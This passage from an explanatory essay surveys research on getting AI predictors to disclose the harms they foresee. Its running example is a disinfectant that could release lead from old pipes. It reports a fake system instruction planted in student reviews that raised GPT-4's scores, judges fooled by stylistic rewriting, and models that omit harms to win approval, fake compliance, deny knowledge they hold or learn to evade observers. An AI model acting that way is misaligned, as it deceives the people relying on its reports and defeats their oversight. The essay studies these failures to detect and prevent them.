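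Proper rules can also differ greatly in how much they reward information. For example, a rule that gives every review the same score is proper, because no report scores higher than the truth. Lu and colleagues therefore searched among proper rules for the one closest to instructors' scores on 22 assignments. Their rule's scores correlated at 0.717 with the instructors' scores, compared with 0.294 for the better of two unadjusted rules. On one assignment, the fitted rule's score depended strongly on points about correctness and hardly at all on points about clarity. Developers could use the same approach to learn how much a judge cares about lead and about taste.

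Asking a language model to compare the two texts and give a score would be simpler. Wu and Hartline tried this with GPT-4, and its scores matched the instructors' closely in two of three courses. But when they added a fake system instruction to students' reviews, asking for a slightly higher score, the average score rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. This happened even though they had warned GPT-4 in the prompt that a review might contain such tricks.

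### Information that rewriting can't add

A predictor can influence a model's score without fake instructions, by sounding more confident or dropping unwelcome facts. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how well different scoring methods hold up against changes like these. All the methods compare a text with a reference on the same subject.

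Some tests removed information. In one, the researchers deleted every other sentence. In another, they also had a language model fill the gaps using only the remaining text. In a third, they replaced the text with a "surface report", written by a model that had seen only the abstract of a paper, the opening of a news article or the question to answer. A method failed one of these tests if its average score didn't fall significantly.

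In other tests, the researchers changed a text without adding information, by appending empty sentences, rewording it, or making its opinions more favourable, less favourable, vaguer or more extreme. A method failed these tests if its average score rose significantly.

Several of the methods they tested try to measure mutual information, which is how much one text tells you about another. Suppose two people review the same paper separately. If the first review mentions an error in a proof, the second is more likely to mention it too, so the reviews share information. Now someone rewrites the first review without seeing the paper or the second review. The new version can't tell you more about the second review than the original did, because the person rewriting it had no new source. This is the data-processing inequality. If *X* is the original text, *X*′ the rewritten one and *Y* the reference,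 then

*I*(*X*′; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

In the disinfectant example, *Y* could be a report written after the change. A description that leaves out the lead has less in common with that report, and three more paragraphs about savings can't make up for the omission.

Nobody can calculate the mutual information between two real texts exactly, so every method uses an estimate. If the estimate is always within *ε* of the true value, rewriting can raise the average score by at most 2*ε*. This limit holds only if the estimate is that accurate for rewritten texts as well as ordinary ones, so the method still needs testing.

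Xu and colleagues' own method was the most reliable. A language model breaks the reference into separate claims and checks whether the text supports each one, then does the same with references on unrelated subjects. The score is the share of claims supported in the correct reference minus the average share supported in the unrelated ones. A description of the disinfectant that omits the lead might support four of the five claims in the follow-up report and none in a report on a bridge, for a score of 0.8. A vague sentence such as "some people will benefit" might support claims in both reports, and the subtraction cancels out its effect.

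| Method | Failed when information was removed (of 37) | Failed when it was not added (of 30) | Correlation with human ratings on four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, claim by claim | 3 | 0 | 0.20 to 0.47 |
| Mutual information, whole text | 15 | 0 | 0.04 to 0.29 |
| Mutual information, word by word | 5 | 7 | 0.11 to 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 4 | 18 | 0.30 to 0.62 |
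| GPT-5-mini as judge | 5 | 19 | 0.26 to 0.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 5 | 20 | 0.32 to 0.57 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 10 | 26 | 0.21 to 0.53 |

The judges agreed with human ratings best but were easy to manipulate. Stating every claim in its most extreme form raised all four judges' scores on all three collections of peer reviews. The judges probably reward style, which would match human ratings of ordinary texts because confident, well-organised writing usually has good content. When a writer changes only the style, it no longer indicates good content. A predictor in training would try many styles and keep whichever scored best, so a judge's agreement with people on ordinary texts is weak evidence of how well it would work as a source of reward.

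Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 manipulation tests as a judge but none when it checked claims for the new method, so the improvement came from how the researchers used the model. Fox and colleagues similarly found that separate verdicts on each fact in clinical notes worked better than one overall score. Passing all 30 manipulation tests isn't enough by itself, because a method that gave every text the same score would also pass them. The whole-text method passed all 30 but failed 15 of the tests that removed information.

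The judges' results overstate their ability to detect missing information. All four lowered their scores on every dataset when half the sentences were deleted, but deletion leaves gaps that are easy to see. On reviews of machine-learning papers, Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 1.40 standard deviations after plain deletion but by only 0.28 after a model had filled the gaps. A selective report resembles the filled-in reviews because it also reads smoothly.

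Surface reports were harder still. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored them higher than the originals on three datasets, by up to 1.18 standard deviations for answers to medical questions. Some of those medical answers may have been better than the originals, since a capable model can often answer a medical question from the question alone. The claim-by-claim method didn't reward surface reports, but it didn't significantly penalise them on those three datasets either.

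Xu and colleagues tested a fixed set of changes to reviews, summaries and answers, not forecasts. They didn't train a model to raise its score under any of the methods, and they suggest that future tests include an adversary that searches for new tricks. The claim-by-claim score has two further weaknesses as a reward for predictors. It gives every item the same weight, as the F1 score does, and it barely penalizes false additions, because an invented harm lowers the score only if it happens to match an unrelated reference.

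### Predicting what a code change will break

Software offers unusually good references, because developers can run a change and see what breaks. *Software World Models* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to predict what a change will break. It focuses on cases where a coding agent's change to one program passes all of that program's tests but breaks another program that depends on it. For example, one service might rename a data field that a second service still looks up by its old name.

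The researchers built simulated systems of four to seven services with shared libraries, databases and settings. They made a change, recorded every component that broke, restored the system, and tried another change. The model learned to list the components that a proposed change would break, given a partial map of the system.

A program then compared the list with the result. Most of the reward was the list's F1 score, with a small bonus for correct formatting. If a change breaks four services, a list that names three of them and nothing else has an F1 score of 0.86, and a list that names only one has 0.4. The scoring used no language model, so persuasive writing couldn't make up for a missed breakage.

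On 90 predictions about new simulated systems, the trained model had an average F1 of 0.571, compared with 0.431 for a simple method that follows the mapped links between components and marks everything it reaches as broken. The trained model did better on breakages that spread through links missing from the map, while the simple method did better where the map was complete.

In a separate test, agents had to list the components at risk from a change and then choose which to fix in advance. Training improved both steps:

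| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Affected components listed, simulated systems | 44.4% | 58.6% |
| Services left broken per task, simulated systems | 0.600 | 0.363 |
| Affected components listed, real software libraries | 27.6% | 49.9% |
| Services left broken per task, real software libraries | 0.387 | 0.309 |

The trained agent still missed about two-fifths of the affected components in simulated systems and half of them in real libraries. The models were small, with 3 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better. As in the tests of predictive guardrails, the agent could have missed a component because it didn't foresee the breakage or because it didn't report it. The score penalises both failures, which makes it useful for training agents to give complete forecasts.

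An agent may break fewer services after training without having learned to foresee consequences. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained agents on simulated household tasks by rewarding them for predicting what they would observe next. Some agents trained on the true outcomes and others on outcomes from unrelated actions. The share of correct predictions was 57.00% with true outcomes, 27.25% with mismatched ones and 45.75% without training. But single-attempt task success rose from 11.48% to 37.30% with true outcomes and to 34.55% with mismatched ones. Random rewards also raised it, to 30.41%. The training seems to have changed how the agents chose actions, for instance by making them consider more alternatives. Developers who want complete forecasts therefore have to measure the forecasts directly. Su and colleagues did so, and they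 note that isolating the effect of their training objective would require a comparison with ordinary training.

Another drawback of F1 as a reward is that it isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose a change has a 30% chance of breaking one service and can't break anything else. If an empty list gets full marks when nothing breaks, listing the service scores 0.3 on average and leaving it out scores 0.7, so the model does best by not mentioning the risk. Yet the researchers assign a penalty of 0.05 to fixing a service in advance and 0.25 to leaving it broken, which makes a fix worthwhile whenever the risk is above 20%. They recover probabilities by sampling up to 64 lists and counting how often each service appears, but a person who reads only one list doesn't get those probabilities.

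This matters most where breakages are rare. On the real libraries, a baseline that always predicted "nothing breaks" got a fairly high average F1, so Su and colleagues also report results for changes that did break something.

When testing a component cost 0.01 or 0.02, agents that tested every component did better than agents that relied on the model's predicted probabilities. Forecasts are more valuable when testing is expensive or can't be undone, but developers also have the fewest outcomes to train on in those cases.

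### Actions that nobody can rerun

A town can't restore its water supply to last week's state and try another disinfectant. Simulation, delayed scoring and audits of a random sample can each replace part of what Su and colleagues had:

| Obstacle | Simulation | Delayed scoring | Random audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected plans have no outcomes | Yes, if it is accurate | No | Only for plans that are safe to try |
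| Effects arrive late | Partly | Yes, but slowly | No |
| Long lists can be padded | No | No | No |
| Nobody measures some harms | No | Partly | Partly |

If the judge rejects the disinfectant, nobody learns whether it would have released lead. This can make even a proper scoring rule reward hiding harm. Suppose the score for the question about lead is 1 minus the squared error, and plans that don't go ahead get no score. If the predictor reports its 30% belief and the judge rejects the plan, the predictor gets nothing. If it leaves out the lead and the judge approves the plan, it scores 0.7116 on average, so the scoring rule has become a form of approval training. If the rule used penalties instead of positive scores, a predictor could avoid them by inventing harms until the judge rejected the plan.

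Developers could remove both incentives by carrying out a random 1% of rejected plans and multiplying those scores by 100. The honest description would then score 0.01 × 100 × 0.79 = 0.79 on average, again 0.0784 more than silence. That might be acceptable for the layout of a web page, but a utility can't release lead into 3,000 homes to score a forecast.

Testing actions in simulation is safer. Su and colleagues ran several competing changes from the same starting point, so they had outcomes for the changes an agent would have rejected as well as for its first choice. The utility could similarly run treated water through old pipes in a laboratory, but the results would still depend on whether those pipes resembled the ones in people's homes.

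**Late effects.** Developers can store a predictor's description of an action's consequences and score it when the results arrive. This works well when the result is a web page that loads in a second. If the result is lead contamination that takes five years to show up, the developers may have replaced the predictor by then. They could instead train the new predictor on old decisions, giving it only documents from before each one was carried out. But a language model may already have read about what happened, so its score would reflect what it remembers rather than how well it predicts.

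A simulation can shorten the wait for outcomes only if its builders know how to speed up the processes involved. Developers can also score forecasts against early measurements, but scoring a predictor after one month does not reward it for mentioning harms that appear in the second year.

A proper scoring rule doesn't discourage padding with useless statements. If a description gives some rare problem a 2% chance and the base rate is 2%, it scores the same as if it had left the problem out. A predictor could add a thousand such lines without lowering its score, and the judge might then overlook the line about lead. Scoring against more outcomes wouldn't change this.

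A small charge for each item would help. With a charge of *k* and an importance weight of *w*, the predictor gains by mentioning an event only if

*w*(*p* − *b*)² > *k*

Let *k* be 0.01. An event with a weight of 1 is then worth mentioning only if its probability differs from the base rate by more than 10 percentage points. For lead, which has a weight of 12, the threshold is about 3 points. Developers have to choose the weights well, because too low a weight on a serious harm would reward the predictor for leaving it out. The charge also doesn't control emphasis, since a brief mention of lead and a prominent one can earn the same score.

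**Unmeasured harms.** If the utility never tests water at the tap, its records won't show any lead, even if lead is present. Developers who treat "not recorded" as "didn't happen" would train the predictor to leave lead out of its predictions. A predictor that reported a 30% chance would receive a penalty of 0.09 every time, while one that said nothing would receive 0.0004. It is better to leave a question unscored when nobody has measured the outcome.

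Simulation doesn't solve this, because it produces only the effects someone built into it. In the experiments with real libraries, a component counted as broken only if its own tests failed, so damage that no test covered didn't affect the score. Delayed scoring helps when a harm eventually becomes obvious, for instance when doctors find lead in children's blood. Developers can then add a question about that harm to the list and correct the old scores.

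Audits can find some harms sooner. Developers could choose 1% of completed actions at random and pay specialists to investigate them thoroughly. Multiplying the scores for those actions by 100 would make the average penalty for omitting a harm the same as if specialists investigated every action. The predictor must not know in advance which actions will be chosen. The scores would vary a lot, and a small sample would miss most rare harms, just as a small set of past records would.

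Even thorough auditors find only what they think to test for. A predictor can leave a predicted harm out of its report without penalty if nobody else has thought of it, and developers who score only outcomes cannot reward the predictor for reporting that harm.

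## Whether a predictor can be made to tell what it knows

If developers could see everything a predictor expects, they could compare that with its description and find every omission, including harms that no person has thought of. But any record of those expectations exists only inside the model, so developers have to get the model to report them or read them from its internal states.

### The diamond in the vault

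Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain it with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for the actions whose video is rated highest. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they have to judge by the video. One sequence might involve tampering with the camera while a thief takes the diamond. The predicted video would still show a diamond on its pedestal, and people would approve.

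To predict that video correctly, the predictor had to take the tampering into account, so information about it is somewhere in the model even though the video doesn't show it. More cameras would help, but a capable enough system might find plans that fool all of them. Christiano and his co-authors would rather ask the model directly, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

To get an answer, they add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which can draw on the predictor's internal calculations. Developers train it on scenes that people fully understand, such as ones where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They then hope that it will also answer honestly about scenes that people can't understand. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

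- A **direct translator** converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is inside the vault.
- A **human simulator** works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

People are right about every training scene, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. Their answers differ only when a video fools people, and the training can't include such scenes because nobody could label them correctly. If people do mislabel a few scenes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes.

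Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method for which they can describe one plausible failure. They don't claim that training would usually produce a human simulator. A developer who used this training might get an honest reporter, but couldn't tell from the training scores whether they had.

### The same problem in prose

For the water utility, the description takes the place of the video. Suppose graders mark the predictor's descriptions of 1,000 plans for completeness. The graders know every important consequence of 990 plans, but each of the other ten has a harm that only the predictor foresees. A predictor that includes only what the graders expect gets full marks on all 1,000. A predictor that includes everything important it foresees can at best match that score, and it loses marks on the ten plans if the graders mistake the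 unfamiliar harm for an error.

Hiding something is also easier in prose. A plan for the vault has to include an action that fools the camera, but the predictor can hide the lead by not mentioning it.

Even a reporter that answered every question honestly could still give incomplete descriptions, because someone would have to ask about the pipes. Christiano and colleagues also consider a broader question, whether the video shows what is really happening. If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works. The closest equivalent for prose is "Does this description leave out anything that would change the verdict?" An honest "yes" would be just as useful. But the answer depends on the judge's values as well as physical facts, so it is harder to translate than the position of a diamond.

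### A proposed remedy and its counterexample

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the report on the vault, offered prizes for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* describes the main ideas among 197 proposals, with a counterexample to each. One idea, from Sam Marks, starts with a thief who puts a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera. The screen goes up faster with each attempt, and by the tenth it goes up between two frames, so the camera records nothing odd.

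The ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, so a direct translator would give almost the same answers about both, but a human simulator would report the diamond missing in the ninth and safe in the tenth. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little.

The counterexample is a predictor whose internal state doesn't change smoothly with the world. If it represents the world as a list of sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the state but reverses a sentence's meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then change abruptly too, and the penalty could apply to it instead of the human simulator. This is a realistic concern for language models that reason in writing, since "the pipes will release lead" and "the pipes will not release lead" differ by one word.

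Developers could test whether a predictor reports what it knows or what its graders would believe. They could give it a water utility's survey of old pipes every time, and vary only what it is told the graders have: the whole survey, a summary, or nothing. The plan and its consequences stay the same. If the predictor stops mentioning the lead when it is told the graders have no survey, it is writing what they would believe. Developers can run this test only with harms they already know about.

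### Rewarding admissions separately

Another approach is to have the model answer first and then report what was wrong with its answer in a second text. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early trial of this method with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. In response to a system message, the model writes a report with three parts: the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, an analysis of whether it met them, and any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for reporting a violation.

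In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled each sentence "(12)" or "(18)" without getting the lengths right, which might fool a careless grader. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time on average. This appears to be a share of all responses rather than of violations. If the model broke instructions in half of its responses, it would have failed to confess about 9% of the violations.

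OpenAI also trained a model using the same weak, easily tricked grader for both its answers and its confessions. The answers increasingly exploited the grader's mistakes, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that will convince a grader.

It is less clear that the training made the model more honest. A researcher at Anthropic, whose group had run similar experiments, pointed out that OpenAI's tests encouraged bad behaviour in the main answer but gave the model no obvious reason to lie in the confession. The model already confessed fairly well before the training, and when the OpenAI team checked the cases where it had failed to confess, they found no intentional omissions. The training may have made the confessions more thorough instead.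 The OpenAI team replied that the weak-grader experiment did involve dishonesty that arose by itself, though they hadn't repeated the experiment without confession training for comparison.

Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested models under stronger pressure to lie, including some trained to lie about particular facts. Training on honest self-reports about other subjects raised average honesty from 27% to 52% across five tests. But a channel reserved for honest answers worked no better than making the assistant more honest in general. Honesty training also seemed to help only when it covered situations where the model would otherwise have lied. To train a predictor this way, developers would have to find cases where it knows about a harm and leaves it out, which is the problem they started with.

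### Confessing to an omission in a forecast

Developers could adapt the method by asking the predictor, after each description, to list the important consequences it expected but left out. Under the approval training described earlier, leaving out the lead earns a point. If disclosure has its own reward, the predictor can keep that point and earn more by listing the omission. During training, the judge would have to score the description before reading the list, but in actual use it would read both before approving anything. If developers later trained the predictor on those real verdicts, it would again lose approvals by disclosing omissions.

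A model's confession about its own conduct is much easier to check than a predictor's list of what it left out. A grader can count the words in a sentence, and the user's instructions provide a finite list of what to look for. But a description of the disinfectant doesn't show what else the predictor expected. A grader that doesn't know about the pipes would give full marks to a list of omissions that includes only two minor delays, so the reward again favours a predictor that writes what the grader believes.

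The method might still reveal some omissions, because a grader can often confirm a harm that it would not have thought of. For example, once lead is on the list, the grader can look up what the disinfectant does to old pipes. Developers could reward each admission that proves true, but not invented ones. Greater thoroughness would also be valuable, even if it had nothing to do with honesty.

OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from confusion, often because the model hadn't detected its own mistake. Similarly, a predictor that doesn't connect the disinfectant with the pipes couldn't report that it had left the connection out.

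### A predictor with no stake in the verdict

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose removing the predictor's reason to mislead. Their predictor receives a statement and some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true instead of writing a description. The ideal answer is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a fixed starting belief and a fixed set of data.

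Training must be consequence-invariant, meaning that developers never reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. This rules out both approval training and choosing between two versions of a predictor by comparing how well their forecasts turned out after release. The predictor still learns to forecast the effects of actions, and developers can add observed outcomes to the data for a later training run.

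A forecast can also affect whether it comes true. If the predictor gives a high probability of lead, the utility may drop the plan, and no lead will appear. Training is therefore based on what would happen if the system gave a particular answer, with that answer treated as imposed from outside. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues write in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview of the same project, that ensuring accurate answers to such questions "remains an open problem".

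In its strongest form, the argument addresses both main worries about a predictor's honesty. Approval training rewards a predictor for leaving out the lead, so more training makes the problem worse. With this approach, as with a proper scoring rule, only the honest probabilities get a perfect score, whatever the judge would prefer.

The design is also meant to separate the direct translator from the human simulator. It labels most text in the training data as something that a particular source claimed. "An engineer wrote that old pipes will release lead" and "Old pipes will release lead" are therefore different statements with different probabilities. Whenever the data contain a claim, training must also include the claim's truth as a possible explanation for why someone made it. A single fact about pipes can explain many engineers' reports, laboratory measurements and residents' complaints,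 so learning that fact should account for the data more efficiently than learning separately what each person tends to write.

### What the safety argument assumes

Bengio and colleagues also ask whether imperfect training could produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They group predictors by how far their answers are from the honest ones, and prove that

*P*(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

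Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* limits how much training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

They expect *R* to be tiny for harms that require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, and the predictor has to misjudge 100 crucial messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They expect *C* to be small because training contains no signal that points towards harmful predictors.

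In the disinfectant example, one error is enough to cause harm. If 1% of predictors underestimated the lead badly enough for the plan to go ahead, the same calculation would give a risk of 1%. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes from their guarantee, so it offers little protection against a single missed harm. Honest mistakes can also do more damage in a large search, because the search may select plans whose harms the predictor missed.

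The proof is short and relies heavily on its assumptions. Nobody can directly calculate *C* or *R* in practice. The paper lists what labelling sources must achieve but doesn't give a finished method, and its accuracy results apply as data and computing power grow without limit. It also assumes that the predictor understands factual statements as people intend them. If most of the evidence about lead comes from written reports, "the pipes will release lead" might come to mean something closer to "reports will mention lead", and the human simulator problem would return. Bengio and colleagues expect such a meaning to conflict with measurements and other evidence, and recommend testing this.

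They say the problem of latent knowledge is only partly solved, because the model could hold beliefs that it can't express as statements. Their accuracy argument also doesn't rule out a predictor that has worked out something its answers never reveal.

### Who chooses the questions

If all these assumptions hold, the predictor gives an honest probability for each statement it receives, but its answers together may not be a complete description. If someone asks about money, taste, by-products and retraining, the predictor can answer those questions perfectly without revealing anything about lead.

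In this design, a second component proposes statements for the predictor to assess. It searches for statements that help explain or answer the current question, which are not always those that matter most to a judge. For a question about taste, it might propose a statement about chlorine and never propose one about the pipes.

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that this component doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the neutral predictor checks whatever it proposes. They compare this arrangement to a proof system, in which a reliable verifier can benefit from an unreliable source's advice. The argument works when the component proposes a false statement, such as "no lead will be released", because the predictor gives it a low probability. But if the component proposes nothing about lead, the predictor has nothing to check. A component trained for approval could therefore produce a selective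 report even if every probability in it was honest.

A broad question could expose some of these omissions. Developers can ask for the probability that a plan will seriously harm anyone's health, without naming a cause. An honest answer covers every route to that harm that the predictor can foresee, including lead. They can then ask how likely it is that such harm will happen without any of the harms in the description:

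| Harms to health in the description | Chance of serious harm from some other cause |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Lead | 1% |

These figures are invented, but they show how the check would work. The 31% shows that something is missing. Developers could find out what by asking about harm from the water, the building work and so on, then breaking the most likely source into narrower ones until they reached the pipes.

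The predictive guardrail in Bengio and colleagues' design already uses a broad question of this kind. It compares the log-odds of a harmful event, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), with and without an action. If the plan raises the chance of harm from 2% to 30%, the log-odds rise by about 3.0, and the guardrail blocks the plan if its limit is lower than that. It doesn't need a description, so it works even if nobody mentions lead.

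However, the developers have to define the harmful event. A question about health won't reveal a loss of privacy, and a question about serious harm may miss many small harms. Bengio and colleagues call choosing the right event a very difficult normative question, and leave open whether designers will do so. They also warn that the predictor's quick answers can be inconsistent. It might estimate a 5% chance of serious harm when asked in general, but a 30% chance of serious harm from lead when asked about the pipes. The general question would then miss the omission even though the predictor had no goal of hiding it.

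### Reading withheld knowledge from inside the model

Developers could also try to read the predictor's expectations from its activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes text. A common tool is a probe, a simple program trained to predict some property from those numbers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises earlier work in which probes recovered correct answers from models whose written answers were wrong.

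Probes for truth can miss omissions. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) trains such probes on Chinese models, using paired instructions that ask for either accurate or false information. Even a perfect probe of this kind would pass the description that leaves out the lead, because every sentence in it is true. Someone could instead have the model read "this plan will release lead" and check whether the probe registers it as true, but they would have to think of lead first.

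Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model, for example, wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers then tried to uncover the secret information, using methods with and without access to the models' internal states, such as activations. In the most effective methods, which needed no such access, they wrote the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue it.

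Developers could try the same with a predictor by starting its reply with "The most serious consequence missing from this description is". The model might continue with the lead, or it might invent something, because the opening assumes that something is missing. The researchers could also check every guess in the experiment, because they had planted the secrets themselves.

### Detecting how much a model conceals

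Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, looked for signs of concealment. They had language models play The Chameleon, a party game in which every player except one, the chameleon, knows a secret word. Each player says one related word, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. A chameleon who is caught can still win by guessing the secret word, so the other players have to show that they know it without giving it away.

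The models were bad at identifying the chameleon, the one player who doesn't know the secret word, without giving the word away. In four-player games between copies of GPT-5, the informed players identified the chameleon 64% of the time, but it then guessed the word every time, so they never won. They would have won about 23% of games by ignoring the secret and saying nothing informative.

The researchers then told two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, how revealing to be, and recorded their activations over 700 games. The main direction in which the activations varied followed the instructed level. To test whether this direction affected what the models wrote, the researchers pushed the activations along it towards concealment. Chameleons that Llama players had found guessed the word 48% of the time, compared with 86% normally and 68% when the researchers only told the players to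 be cryptic. The 48% is imprecise because it comes from only about 21 games, but the rate also fell with Qwen, though by less.

A developer might monitor a similar direction while a predictor writes, and examine a description more closely if the signal suggests concealment. The signal would indicate how much the predictor was holding back, but not what. It might also miss a predictor's habitual omissions, since the researchers found the direction by telling models to be more or less revealing. They didn't test descriptions of consequences.

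### Training a model to report on itself

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) comes closer to asking a model what it has withheld. The researchers added a role called the observer to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer shares the assistant's weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and can use the calculations behind the assistant's answers. The researchers train it by rewarding answers about the assistant that match what the assistant actually does. For example, the observer estimates how likely the assistant is to behave a certain way if a user changes the prompt, and the researchers compare that estimate with a sample of real responses.

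They tested it on five kinds of misconduct that it had not trained on, including agreeing with users under pressure, cheating on coding tasks and falsely claiming to have run code. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen case of misconduct a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
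| Assistant after general honesty training | 0.864 |
| Outside model reading the conversation | 0.828 |
| Separate model interpreting the activations | 0.796 |
| Asking the ordinary assistant | 0.776 |

Two larger outside models, trained on the same data as the observer, scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that sharing the assistant's weights helped. But when the methods could reason and had to state a probability, the observer scored 0.823, about the same as an outside model reading the conversation (0.822).

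The test closest to withheld knowledge put a harmless biology or chemistry question in a dangerous context and checked whether the assistant changed its answer. On those 146 cases, the observer did slightly worse than the best other method. All the tests asked yes-or-no questions about a behaviour the researchers had named, so they didn't measure the accuracy of the observer's longer answers, which a developer would need for a list of unreported consequences. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* also leaves open whether the observer can report internal states that don't show up in the assistant's behaviour.

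The researchers advise against training the assistant on the observer's reports, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer. A developer could use an observer to block a predictor's suspicious descriptions, but penalising the predictor for what the observer finds might teach it to hide omissions better.

The test with dangerous contexts suggests a way to create examples of withheld forecasts without waiting for outcomes. A developer could ask a predictor what the disinfectant does to old pipes, without presenting a plan for approval. If the predictor answers correctly but leaves out the lead when it describes the plan, the developer has found an omission. With many such cases, the developer could train an observer to report what descriptions leave out. But every case would involve a harm that someone had thought to ask about, so the observer's training score would be the same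 whether it learned to report whatever the predictor expects or only the harms a developer would think of.
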